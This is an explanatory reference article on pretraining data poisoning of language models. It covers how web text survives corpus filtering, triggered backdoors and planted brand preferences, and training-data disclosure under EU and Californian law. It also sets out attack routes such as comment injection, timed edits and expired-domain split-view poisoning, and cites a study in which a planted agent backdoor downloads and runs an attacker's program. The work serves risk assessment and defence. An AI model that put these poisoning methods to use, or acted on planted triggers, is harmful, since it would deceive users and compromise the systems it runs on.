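# Undisclosed training data and the risk of pretraining poisoning in frontier AI models

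## What a pretraining corpus is and how it can be poisoned

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, gets most of its knowledge from pretraining. In this first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents, called the corpus. Developers measure a corpus in tokens, which are roughly words or parts of words, and recent corpora contain trillions of them. Post-training then uses fine-tuning on examples, preference training and reinforcement learning to turn the text predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that runs commands and uses tools.

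Much of the corpus comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. Pretraining poisoning means planting documents in the corpus to change how the trained model behaves. The companies with the most capable models describe their corpora only in general terms, so outsiders who want to judge the danger have to start from open corpora built by other groups.

### From web page to training text

Before a model can learn from a web page, a crawler (a program that downloads pages automatically) has to fetch it. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers, GPTBot and ClaudeBot. Many developers also use Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of web pages, published in dated releases. Common Crawl saves each page as the server sends it, before any scripts run. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) that most advertising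 therefore never reaches the archive.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public account of what happens next. It comes from the Allen Institute for AI, which releases its models together with their training data. The institute began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases, counting a page again each time the crawler returned to it. A program first extracted the readable text from each page's code. Simple rules then removed pages from blocklisted spam and adult sites, documents that were too short or too long, documents full of symbols or repetition, and anything not in English. That removed 84.6% of the documents and left 38.8 billion. These rules would probably not remove a few plain paragraphs about a pump.

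The team then removed duplicates. Exact copies made up 67% of what was left. Near-copies, such as the same article under two different site headers, made up 23% of the remainder, and the team kept the most recently crawled version from each group. A last pass cut passages of 500 bytes or more that recurred across documents, leaving at least one occurrence of each. If ten websites had copied the pump page word for word, one copy would survive. Deduplication therefore works against an attacker who fills ten thousand pages with one identical text. It works much less well against a two-sentence remark inserted into ten thousand different pages, because the pages differ and the remark is too short for the 500-byte rule.

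A classifier then scored the surviving 9.7 billion documents for quality. The team had trained it to prefer text resembling chat-assistant answers and plain-language explanations, which favours the pump page and any planted text written in that style. A second classifier sorted the documents into 24 topics. To decide how much of each topic to use, the team trained many tiny models on different blends and compared their test results. The best blend was weighted heavily towards science and software. Within each topic, the team dropped the lowest-scoring pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. The final mixture contained 5.93 trillion tokens, 76.1% of them from Common Crawl, and drew on 3.15 billion web documents, about one in eighty of the copies in the raw collection.

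So the pump page may appear in the training data once, seven times or not at all. It may also appear again in midtraining, a shorter stage in which Ettinger and colleagues trained on 100 billion tokens of selected text, more than a fifth of it high-quality Common Crawl pages. Other midtraining text was synthetic, made by language models that turned Reddit posts into flashcards and Wikipedia articles into questions and answers. A claim from a web page can therefore enter training in wording that nobody published.

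Other teams arrange the same steps differently. The *CuraWeb* (2026) pipeline, which draws on Common Crawl releases from 2013 to 2024, removes exact duplicates before it applies its blocklist or selects for quality. Removing these duplicates cuts the corpus from 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. The developers of *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, used a different text extractor, added a classifier for prohibited content and fine-tuned language models to judge quality. Frontier developers very likely run similar pipelines, but their thresholds, their repetition rates and the yield of their private crawlers are unknown, and each would change how many planted documents get through.

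### Backdoors and planted preferences

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. Its examples include Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users corrupted in less than a day in 2016, and mass mailings meant to retrain Gmail's spam filter. Those attacks relied on systems that kept updating from new input. A pretraining corpus, however, closes on some date, so an attacker has to add poisoned data before then.

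A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. For example, suppose someone publishes several hundred pages on which a pancake recipe always follows the phrase "seven copper herons". If the attack works, a model trained on those pages answers normally until the phrase appears in its input, and then produces a pancake recipe. Researchers measure the attack success rate, which is the share of test prompts containing the trigger on which the model shows the planted behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker also wants the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent, and they point out that standard evaluations can therefore miss a backdoor.

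A trigger can be ordinary text rather than a strange phrase. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) used file paths containing a company's name, which would occur on that company's machines without further effort by the attacker.

The other kind of planted behaviour has no trigger. The same person might publish hundreds of pages claiming that the Halden, a brand invented for this example, is the best bicycle pump on the market. A model trained on those pages would then favour the Halden whenever any user asked about pumps. Graf and colleagues tested this sort of poisoning with real companies, planting short exchanges that favoured Citroën over Renault or Boeing over Airbus.

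The boundary between the two is less sharp than the examples suggest. The Halden preference shows only when someone mentions pumps, so the topic acts a little like a trigger. NIST also has a category in between, targeted poisoning, for attacks that change a model's output on a small number of chosen inputs. For an assessor, the useful difference is how someone could discover the behaviour. Anyone shopping for a pump might notice that the model favours Halden, but nobody would type "seven copper herons" by accident. Even if noticed, the Halden preference is harder to recognise as poisoning than a pancake recipe given in reply to a tax question, because the model could have learned the preference from cyclists' honest opinions on the web.

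### The outsider, the supplier and the insider

This reference concerns the outsider, someone who can publish on the web but has no access to the developer's systems. In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) describe an outsider who controls at most a small fraction of the training data and does not know whether or when a crawler will collect what they post. Graf and colleagues assume the outsider can run publicly released filtering tools on a planted text before posting it. Hu and colleagues study an outsider who knows nothing about the model's design, the rest of the corpus or the later training.

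A dataset supplier is in a better position because it knows that its data will be used, and roughly in what form. Developers buy, license or download collections that others have assembled, and NIST treats this dependence as a supply-chain problem. Contractors who write examples for fine-tuning are also suppliers. Souly and colleagues mention that an attacker could infiltrate them, but say that researchers have studied the feasibility of this less than that of poisoning the web. An insider works for the developer and can alter data, code or the model itself. Zingg and colleagues list internal defences against insiders, such as code review, data audits and access restrictions. They also consider a malicious developer, but that is a problem of trust in the company and falls outside this reference.

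Secrecy about the corpus affects outsiders, suppliers and insiders differently. An outsider can't see the list of sources or the filter settings, which would help in designing text that survives filtering. But independent researchers can't search the corpus for what the outsider planted. A supplier already knows its own contribution, so secrecy hides less from it, and the public may never learn that the supplier was involved. Secrecy doesn't hinder an insider with access to the data. It only excludes outside reviewers, leaving the company's own controls as the only safeguard.

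### Pretraining is not live search

Many assistants now search the web while answering. A false page found this way can cause a wrong answer even if the page was never in the training corpus, but people often report such cases as poisoned training data.

In a well-known example from February 2026, a BBC journalist published a blog post of invented facts about technology journalists' skill at eating hot dogs. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google's AI Overviews soon repeated them as true, according to *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026), an entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents. The security writer Bruce Schneier's blog covered the case under the headline *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026). A reader's comment there quotes an account by the chatbot Grok that put the delay between publication and repetition at about 24 hours.

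If that figure is even roughly right, pretraining cannot be the explanation. A page that is one day old reaches users through search instead. The larger Olmo 3 model took about 47 days to pretrain, including midtraining, and its web data stopped at the end of 2024, almost a year before the release. For JoyAI-LLM Flash, about six months passed between the last crawl and the published description.

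NIST distinguishes the two attacks by what the attacker controls. "Training data control" means inserting or modifying training samples, while "resource control" means modifying documents or web pages that the model will take in at the time of use. The defences differ accordingly. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) names approved-source lists and filtering of retrieved pages as defences against attacks through live content, and records of data origin, deduplication and scans for poison as defences against attacks through the corpus. Poisoning through the corpus also lasts longer. After a false page is taken down, live search will eventually stop finding it, but a model that absorbed the page in pretraining keeps whatever it learned and gives users no link to trace the claim.

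One attack can combine corpus poisoning with live web content. The same false page may mislead a model that searches the web today and enter the corpus of next year's model. An attacker can also plant a backdoor through pretraining and later put its trigger on a web page for an agent to read. The page then only triggers behaviour that the model learned from the corpus. Hu and colleagues tested this as one of their set-ups.

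### Five questions for an assessment

To judge how much danger pretraining poisoning poses to a given model, an assessor has to answer five questions:

1. Can planted text get into the corpus?
2. How much of it gets in?
3. Does that amount change the model?
4. Does the change survive post-training?
5. What harm follows?

The first two concern exposure, meaning how likely planted text is to enter a model's corpus and in what quantity. Graf and colleagues express the likelihood as the product of three probabilities: that the attacker can place text on a given page, that the crawl and text extraction capture it, and that the filters let it through. Quantity can be measured by the poison count, which is the number of planted documents or tokens, or by the poison rate, which is their share of the whole corpus. The same count can give very different rates. In the experiments of Souly and colleagues,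 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Repetition also complicates the count, since one planted page with a high quality score may pass through training seven times.

The answers to both exposure questions depend entirely on the undisclosed corpus. Outsiders can estimate them from open corpora, but only a search of the actual corpus, along with a record of how often each document was used, would settle them.

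The third and fourth questions concern susceptibility, meaning how strongly a given quantity of planted text in the corpus changes a model's behaviour. Answering them depends partly on knowing the corpus. Researchers can poison their own models and measure the effect without help from the frontier developers. But to apply the result to a commercial model, they have to guess how many planted documents its corpus contains, how often they were repeated, and how much clean training followed them. Post-training adds a second hidden dataset, and experiments have so far given conflicting results about its effect. In Graf and colleagues' experiments, planted brand preferences largely faded in the bigger models, while in Hu and colleagues' experiments, backdoors lasted through every later stage of training and grew stronger with model size. An assessor can at least question the finished model directly,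 though finding a backdoor this way requires knowing or guessing the trigger.

The harm from poisoning depends mostly on how people use the model. If the planted behaviour makes a chatbot recite a pancake recipe, it wastes the user's time. In an agent with access to a company's computers, it could be a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program, which is what Hu and colleagues planted in their agent. An assessor can find out what a model has permission to do in a particular deployment, and so set an upper limit on the possible damage, without seeing the corpus. But while the data stays undisclosed, the assessor can't see which behaviour was planted, if any.

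## What the developer has disclosed

As of late 2026, a European law and a Californian law require developers to describe their training data publicly, and the leading companies have done so for many of their models. OpenAI, for instance, has disclosed that the training text of GPT-6 Astra runs to more than 10 trillion tokens and includes data from Common Crawl and pages collected by OpenAI's own crawler.

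Estimating a model's exposure to poisoning requires knowing which websites and Common Crawl releases its training data came from, how much text came from each source and how many times the model was trained on it. The companies mostly leave this information out, though some of them published a good part of it until early 2023.

### From source tables to general descriptions

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, a predecessor of the first ChatGPT model, listed five training sources: filtered Common Crawl pages, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, two collections of books, and English-language Wikipedia. For each source, OpenAI gave the number of tokens, the share of the training mix, and how many times the model trained on it. Common Crawl supplied 60% of the mix. Wikipedia had only 3 billion tokens, but the model trained on it more than three times, so a sentence planted there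 would have influenced the model more than the same sentence on an ordinary web page. However, OpenAI identified the book collections only as Books1 and Books2.

Meta's February 2023 paper on the first Llama model was more precise. It gave the share of training data from each of seven sources, with Common Crawl at 67%, and stated that Meta had used five Common Crawl releases from 2017 to 2020. The model was trained on most of the text once, and on Wikipedia and the books about twice. Someone who suspected a planted page could have searched for it in those releases and roughly estimated the maximum number of times the model was trained on it.

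The following month OpenAI published its report on GPT-4 and declined to describe how it had built the dataset, citing competition and safety. It said only that it had used publicly available data, such as internet data, and data licensed from other companies.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving a point for each specified fact a company had made public. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. The average fell partly because the test was harder, with 55 new indicators and only nine unchanged. Fewer companies also cooperated. Seven prepared their own reports, down from 14 the year before, and the researchers compiled the other six from public material.

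The scores for training data are low. Twelve indicators covered how a company acquired its data, and the average company satisfied 31% of them. Google and Meta reached 33%, Anthropic 25%, OpenAI 8% and xAI zero. Five more indicators covered the data's size, languages and subject areas, whether any third party had access to it, and whether an outsider could reproduce it. The average score on these was 15%. Eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, scored zero. Meta earned one point for publishing the size of its data.

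Wan and colleagues cite copyright lawsuits as a reason companies disclose so little about their sources. But IBM received full marks on both groups of indicators in the same legal climate, and they conclude that much of the difference comes down to each company's choice. IBM's example shows that a commercial developer can disclose its data. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI or Google would lose by doing so, because IBM's model was a modest one that the company estimated had cost $10 million to build.

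Even a good score on this index would leave gaps in what an assessor knows about the training data. A company earns the point for crawling by naming its crawler and explaining how websites can opt out, even if it names none of the sites it crawled. For public datasets, it has to name only the five largest. The index also covers the companies' main models as of May 2025, a few months before the European obligation began.

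### What the European Union requires

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires every company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, including open-source developers, to publish a summary of the model's training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

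The Commission designed the form mainly for copyright holders and secondarily for people whose personal data the companies may have used. The form doesn't mention poisoning. One of its stated aims, to let researchers examine the risks and harms associated with training data, is broad enough to cover poisoning, but nothing in the form follows directly from that aim.

The form has three parts. In the first, the company identifies itself and the model and gives the overall size of the data after filtering. For text, it ticks one of three boxes: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or over 10 trillion. The middle band covers a ten-thousandfold range. The company also gives the date it last collected data.

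The second part covers the sources. The Commission asks for the most detail on datasets that anyone can download, such as Common Crawl snapshots. The developer must name and link to every "large" one, meaning any that makes up more than 3% of the public data for text, images or another medium. If it used only part of a dataset, it must indicate how it chose that part. A developer that used a hundred Common Crawl releases might argue that each falls below 3%, though the Commission forbids splitting a dataset to avoid reporting it.

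On the form, the company only has to say whether it used licensed data and what kind of media that data contains. It has to name other private datasets only if their names are already public. A supplier of poisoned data can therefore stay anonymous.

For pages the company crawled itself, the Commission asks for the crawler's name, its behaviour, the period of collection, a description of the sites, and a list of domain names. The list should contain the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies may list 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

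A list like that would help because it would show which forums, code repositories and wikis supplied a lot of text, and outsiders can post on many of these. It would still miss most small websites, where someone might put up a few hundred pages praising the Halden pump. It would also leave out Common Crawl, because the Commission classes ready-made archives as public datasets. To learn which sites came in through Common Crawl, a reader would need the names of the releases used.

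The Commission's wording gives companies some room to avoid listing the top domains. In the form, the Commission asks for domain names such as "example.com" and suggests a downloadable file. In the explanatory notice, however, it says the top domains should be given "in a summarised narrative form", which a company could take to mean a paragraph about kinds of website. For domains outside the list, the Commission recommends that companies answer when people with a legitimate interest, such as copyright holders, ask whether their site is in the data. Companies may refuse, but a site owner who has found planted text on their pages would have a reason to ask.

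The third part of the form covers copyright opt-outs and the removal of illegal content. It excludes methods of selecting data to make the model more capable, and the Commission says in the notice that it wants to keep exactly how data is curated confidential. The form therefore omits quality thresholds, deduplication rules, the number of times data is repeated, and each source's share of the mix. The summary must cover every stage of training, including post-training, but not web pages that a finished model retrieves while answering.

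### GPT-6 Astra, field by field

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long and dates from 2 September, the day before the model went on the EU market. The table lists its main entries.

| Field | What OpenAI states | What is missing | Bearing on poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of text data | More than 10 trillion tokens | The actual size; the share of each source | Some: gives a ceiling for the poison rate |
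| Latest data | "Some data" from no later than 6 August 2026 | Which data; the cut-off for pretraining | Direct: limits when an attacker could act |
| Public datasets | Common Crawl; others only by kind | Common Crawl releases, a link, how OpenAI chose pages, other names | Direct |
| Licensed data | Neither yes nor no; partnerships that may include access to archives | Partners and amounts | Suppliers rather than outsiders |
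| Other private datasets | Yes, for text, images, audio and video | Suppliers and contents | Suppliers rather than outsiders |
| Crawler | GPTBot, with pages from about March 2013 to May 2026 | How much text it contributed | Direct |
| Crawled websites | Categories, such as technical repositories and community sites | Any domain name | Direct |
| User data | ChatGPT and Codex conversations, subject to users' settings | Amount; stage of training | Some: users are outsiders too |
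| Synthetic data | Output of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed models | Amount; the text those models worked from | Some: a planted claim could return in new words |
| Data from staff and vendors | Examples of professional work, among others | Vendors and amounts | Suppliers and insiders |
| Quality filtering and deduplication | OpenAI mentions both | Methods, thresholds, repetitions | Direct |
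| Opt-outs and illegal content | Respect for robots.txt; screening that "may include" several tools | Which tools OpenAI used | Little |

The size entry is more useful than it looks because it allows a rough estimate of the share that planted text would make up. A million planted tokens would be less than 0.00001% of a corpus of over 10 trillion. The corpus figure excludes repetition during training, since the Commission asks for the size of the data before training begins, and it also includes post-training text. If the effect of poisoning depends mainly on the number of planted documents, as Souly and colleagues argue, knowing the exact size would not change an assessment much.

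Some of the training data dates from only four weeks before Astra's release. Pretraining alone can take longer than that, as it did for the larger Olmo 3 model, so text from early August most likely went into a later stage of Astra's training. May 2026 is a better guess for the date of the last web pages in the corpus, but OpenAI doesn't say at which stage it used those pages.

The start date is odder, because OpenAI says it began crawling in March 2013, more than two years before the company existed. Perhaps the entry includes older pages from archives such as Common Crawl, which belong in another field. If so, the dates provide little information about GPTBot itself, and an assessor who accepted them would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had done 13 years of its own crawling.

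OpenAI's only statement about Common Crawl is that the training data includes text from it. It does not name the releases, so finding the Halden pages in one of them would show only that OpenAI may have used those pages. Searching every release up to the summer of 2026 and finding none of the pages would be more informative, because it would show that they did not enter the training data through Common Crawl, though GPTBot could still have collected them.

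The Commission asks for domain names, but OpenAI lists categories of site: academic and patent repositories, legal and government resources, document-hosting and sharing services, community sites and regional portals. Strangers can usually post on community sites and document-sharing services, so the crawled data includes places open to an attacker. Readers can't tell which sites these are or how much text they contributed.

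Two smaller entries are confusing. Asked whether it has licensing agreements, OpenAI ticks a box marked "Other", which the Commission's form doesn't contain, and refers to broad partnerships. It also says that it did not train on interactions with the model but did train on conversations in ChatGPT and Codex, which both run on OpenAI's models. "The model" most likely means Astra alone, which had no public users before its release. This matters for poisoning because people outside OpenAI can supply training text by chatting as well as by publishing, although those conversations may have been used only in post-training.

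### How other companies compare

*EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, an independent dataset of what these summaries contain, notes that there is no central register of them. The best overview comes from the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, which looks for the summaries and grades them.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes a method for grading public summaries of training content. An evaluator checks a summary against 242 small questions, such as whether it includes both the company's name and its contact details. Each answer gets one point, half a point or nothing, and important questions carry more weight. A second person verifies the scoring. The results become two letter grades, from A+ to F, for transparency and usefulness. Transparency covers how clear, complete,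 consistent and correct the information is, and usefulness covers how easily people can find it, understand it and act on it.

By January 2026 the AI Accountability Lab had found only four summaries, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and Bria AI, plus a Microsoft document that resembled one. It found none from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By 7 August, five days after enforcement began, it had found 39, with another 20 apparently missing, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). On 2 December its *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded, and 46 models without one.

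These are its grades for one model from each of the five largest American developers and for Apertus, the Swiss AI Initiative's family of models.

| Developer | Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Meta | Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | Apertus | A | A+ |

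The grades measure how well a document serves all its readers, most of whom are interested in copyright or privacy. Crawled data is one of eight sections behind each grade, and layout and contact details can also raise or lower it. The difference between Google's C and OpenAI's D+ is therefore almost no evidence of which model is easier to poison, though the gap between either grade and Apertus's is large enough to be informative.

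Blankvoort and colleagues gave the Apertus summary full marks for its section on public datasets, where OpenAI offers one name and a general description. The Swiss team filled in every field and marked those that did not apply. The evaluators treated the usefulness of its crawling section as not applicable, which suggests that the team had no crawler of its own to report and so may have had an easier task. A developer that trains on published datasets can disclose a great deal by naming them, since anyone can then download and search them, whereas naming OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, doesn't give anyone access to the pages it collected.

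The large companies' summaries fall short in different ways. In August the AI Accountability Lab criticised Google for publishing one document for a whole family of models, even where their training differed significantly. This makes it harder to tie a particular source to a particular model. Anthropic published separate summaries for separate models but was vague about when it had collected "some data". In the section on illegal content, xAI described no relevant measures for Grok, though this omission has little to do with poisoned text on ordinary subjects.

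Anthropic gives a little more detail in a separate policy on personal data in training. Its sources include pages collected by ClaudeBot, bought or openly available datasets, physical texts, material from other businesses, some user conversations and data it generates itself. Anthropic does not name any websites in the policy. According to the policy, it may reuse the same training material at several stages and for newer models. A planted page that was collected once could therefore affect later versions of Claude, even after its owner had taken it down.

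Two of the August findings matter most for exposure. No provider had named the specific websites it crawled, and most of those that mentioned Common Crawl did not say which release they had used. Both findings also hold for GPT-6 Astra, whose summary came out almost four weeks later. They very likely hold for the other leading developers too, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta received no grade above C+ on 2 December. Some smaller developers may now name the sites they crawl. The AI Accountability Lab gave an A+ for transparency to Aleph Alpha's Kolibri-1 and to two models from the French company Pleias, and that grade would be hard to earn without listing the crawled sites, unless the company had crawled none.

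An assessor may also find no summary at all. The 46 models on the missing list include GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The group calls the list preliminary, and some of these models may not need a separate document. For example, OpenAI published one for GPT-5.6 Luna, which might also cover Sol if Luna is its base model. Even existing summaries are hard to find. In August OpenAI kept its own on a general help page about the AI Act, apart from its model documentation.

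### California's twelve topics

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to post a high-level summary of their training datasets before they release a generative AI system, or a substantial update to one, to people in the state. It also covers systems released since the start of 2022. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* notes that this includes models no longer in regular use. The law exempts some systems for security, aviation and national defence. The EU, by comparison, gives companies until August 2027 to describe their older models.

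*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) lists the 12 topics. A developer must identify the sources or owners of its datasets, explain how the data serves the system's purpose, give the number of data points, and describe their types. It must also say whether the data includes material protected by copyright or other intellectual property rights, whether it bought or licensed the data, and whether the data contains personal information or aggregate consumer information. The remaining topics are cleaning and processing, the collection period, the dates of first use, and synthetic data.

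A few of California's requirements would help an outsider more than the European form does. California asks when a company first used a dataset, which the EU doesn't, and its question about cleaning isn't limited to opt-outs and illegal material. Its "sources or owners" requirement might also make a developer identify a supplier that the European form would leave anonymous. But California doesn't ask for a list of websites, and it accepts ranges and estimates for the amount of data.

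The companies have described their training data in general terms. OpenAI groups the data for all its systems into public material, data from partnerships, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. xAI also lists broad categories, such as public internet data and third-party material. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* reports that Anthropic had posted a disclosure by March 2026.

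In its California filing, OpenAI says it began collecting data around 2018, but the crawled pages described in its European summary go back to about March 2013. Both dates could be right if OpenAI started in 2018 and acquired older archives, but neither filing explains the difference. Comparing the two filings is easy, and it shows that an assessor shouldn't treat March 2013 as the start of OpenAI's own crawling.

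### Enforcement so far

Europe's AI Office began asking companies for information within weeks of gaining its powers. Accounts differ on whether it sent the first requests on 24 or 29 August 2026. In December the AI Accountability Lab, citing the news outlet Euractiv, still described the office's inquiry into the public summaries as under way.

The office can require a company to correct its summary. If it takes the stricter view of its own form, it could demand the missing domain names. However, it won't compare the summary with the corpus, and the European Commission says it will not check whether a company used specific content in training. If OpenAI left out an important source, the office's supervision would probably not reveal it.

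AB 2013 contains no penalties of its own, so California's attorney general would have to sue under the state's general law against unfair competition. On 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, xAI challenged it in xAI v. Bonta. The company argues that California is forcing it to speak, which the First Amendment restricts, that the law is too vague, and that publishing trade secrets would amount to taking its property without compensation. It says even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that it wants only high-level factual information about a product, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific secret it would have to reveal.

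In early March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that a training dataset could in principle be a trade secret, but according to Mondaq he found xAI's claims abstract because the company had not shown how its datasets differed from its competitors'. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted their summaries, which probably didn't help xAI, but those summaries are so general that they show little about whether a detailed one would expose a secret.

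xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the judges seemed sceptical of the company's position and cited the court's recent decisions on disclosure laws for drug prices and climate change. The climate decision was probably the one of 9 November, which Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026) describes. It offers California only partial comfort. The court let the state demand figures on emissions from a company's own operations and purchased energy, but held that compulsory reports on supply-chain emissions and on climate-related financial risk probably violate the First Amendment.

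A list of datasets looks more like the first kind of information, since the developer knows what it trained on. But xAI could answer that much of its data, like supply-chain emissions, comes from others. One judge, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Popular AI reports that the court had not published a decision as of 28 November. The ruling will settle only whether California may enforce the law against xAI until the constitutional claims are resolved.

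The immediate outcome of the case matters little for judging poisoning risk. If xAI wins, California may lose a few general paragraphs about Grok. If the state wins, it still has to decide whether such paragraphs are enough, and a stricter reading of "sources or owners" could then require the names of datasets and suppliers.

### How to record a disclosure

An assessor who reads several of these documents needs a consistent way to record their contents. For each fact, it is enough to note whether the company stated it, stated it vaguely, or left it out, along with the exact wording. It helps to split each field into single facts first, because a single mark for the whole field would hide differences between them. In the Astra summary, for example, OpenAI names Common Crawl but leaves out the releases.

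A fact counts as stated if an outsider can use it to look something up or rule something out. GPTBot qualifies because website owners can search their server logs for its visits. The figure of more than 10 trillion tokens also qualifies because it sets a minimum. "Community and general-interest sites" is vague because no one could use it to decide whether a particular forum is in the data. Phrases with "may" are also vague. OpenAI writes that its screening for illegal material "may include" keyword rules and classifiers, which doesn't commit it to having used either.

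When a developer has not disclosed a fact, the record should note whether anyone required it to. The Commission asked OpenAI for domain names and received categories instead, so a regulator could pursue the matter. The Commission never asked for deduplication thresholds or the share of text from each source, and disclosing them is up to the company. A developer that names no private suppliers may have dozens, so the record should say "unknown" unless the company states that it has none.

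Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the stated entries by comparing them with the corpus, and tests of the finished model can recover only some of its sources. The record should also include the document's version and date. The Astra summary is version 1, and OpenAI applies it to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". If the company trains the model further on new data that changes the summary, the European Commission expects an update every six months, or sooner if the change is significant. Between updates, a newer Astra may have been trained on web pages published after its only public description.

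## How planted text could reach the corpus

An outsider who wants to get text into a corpus could publish a new website, write on other people's pages, upload code, buy an abandoned web address, or edit a reference work just before someone copies it. Getting text into the finished corpus is harder than putting it online, because corpus builders discard most of the pages they crawl, and an outsider can't be sure in advance which ones they will keep.

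### New websites, comments and code

Text on a new website can reach the corpus only if a crawler finds it, which can take a long time. The Pravda network, a group of websites that publish pro-Kremlin propaganda in bulk, has been building up its English-language site since 2023. Common Crawl held 37 of its articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later, according to *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) by DFRLab, a group at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, that researches influence operations. DFRLab attributes the network's presence in the archive partly to the directory of pages that the site provides for crawlers. Even so, 40,000 pages is a very small share of the roughly 2 billion in each Common Crawl release.

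The way a site loads its text can also keep that text out of a corpus. Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms that distributes state media under other names, loads many of its articles with scripts. Common Crawl doesn't run scripts, and DFRLab found no article text in the archived copies it checked. But a developer's private crawler might run them, so text missing from Common Crawl may still have reached another corpus.

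An attacker who writes on someone else's page does not need to attract a crawler. Graf and colleagues looked for comment systems on 181,857 pages from a late-2025 Common Crawl release and found them on 3.4%. Most of these ran on the blogging software WordPress, and the researchers could post without logging in on a test site with its default settings. Real site owners often moderate comments or block automated posting, so probably fewer than 3.4% of pages would accept a planted comment.

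Wikis are open in a similar way. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) documents links to the network's sites among Wikipedia's sources and in Community Notes, the user-written corrections to posts on X. A link alone adds almost nothing to a corpus, but the risk is more serious if a Wikipedia editor trusts the source and repeats its claim in the article.

Developers also train on public code, and anyone can upload a repository to a site such as GitHub. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a tool that packages deliberately faulty code into repositories and uploads them automatically.

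### Lapsed addresses and timed edits

An attacker who publishes a new page can't be sure that anyone will collect it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, described two ways to remove most of that uncertainty. The attacker can take over lapsed web addresses that a dataset still points to, or edit a site just before someone copies it.

Expired domains are a problem mainly for image datasets. Many of these datasets contain only captions and web addresses, because storing and sharing the pictures would raise problems of cost, privacy or copyright. By the time someone downloads the pictures, some of the domains have expired, and a new owner can put any picture at the old address. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the list and the person who downloads from it see different content.

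"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" examined ten datasets distributed as lists of image links. In LAION-400M, which lists about 400 million images, 0.71% of the images were hosted on expired domains. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of the list, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. New datasets were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day it was released an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

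The team bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests to see whether anyone still downloaded from these lists. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed, and found no sign of an attack.

The maintainers of six datasets, including LAION-400M, have since published a cryptographic hash of each image. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and it stops matching if the file changes at all. Carlini and colleagues gave the most popular download tool an option to check these hashes. However, of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, an older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023 and only 1.1 million matched the original files. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, most of which had probably changed for harmless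 reasons such as resizing. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared came without hashes.

Text corpora are less exposed to this attack. Common Crawl stores the pages themselves, so buying a domain does not change releases that are already public. The new owner could publish pages there and wait for the next crawl, but those pages would have to pass the same filters as any others.

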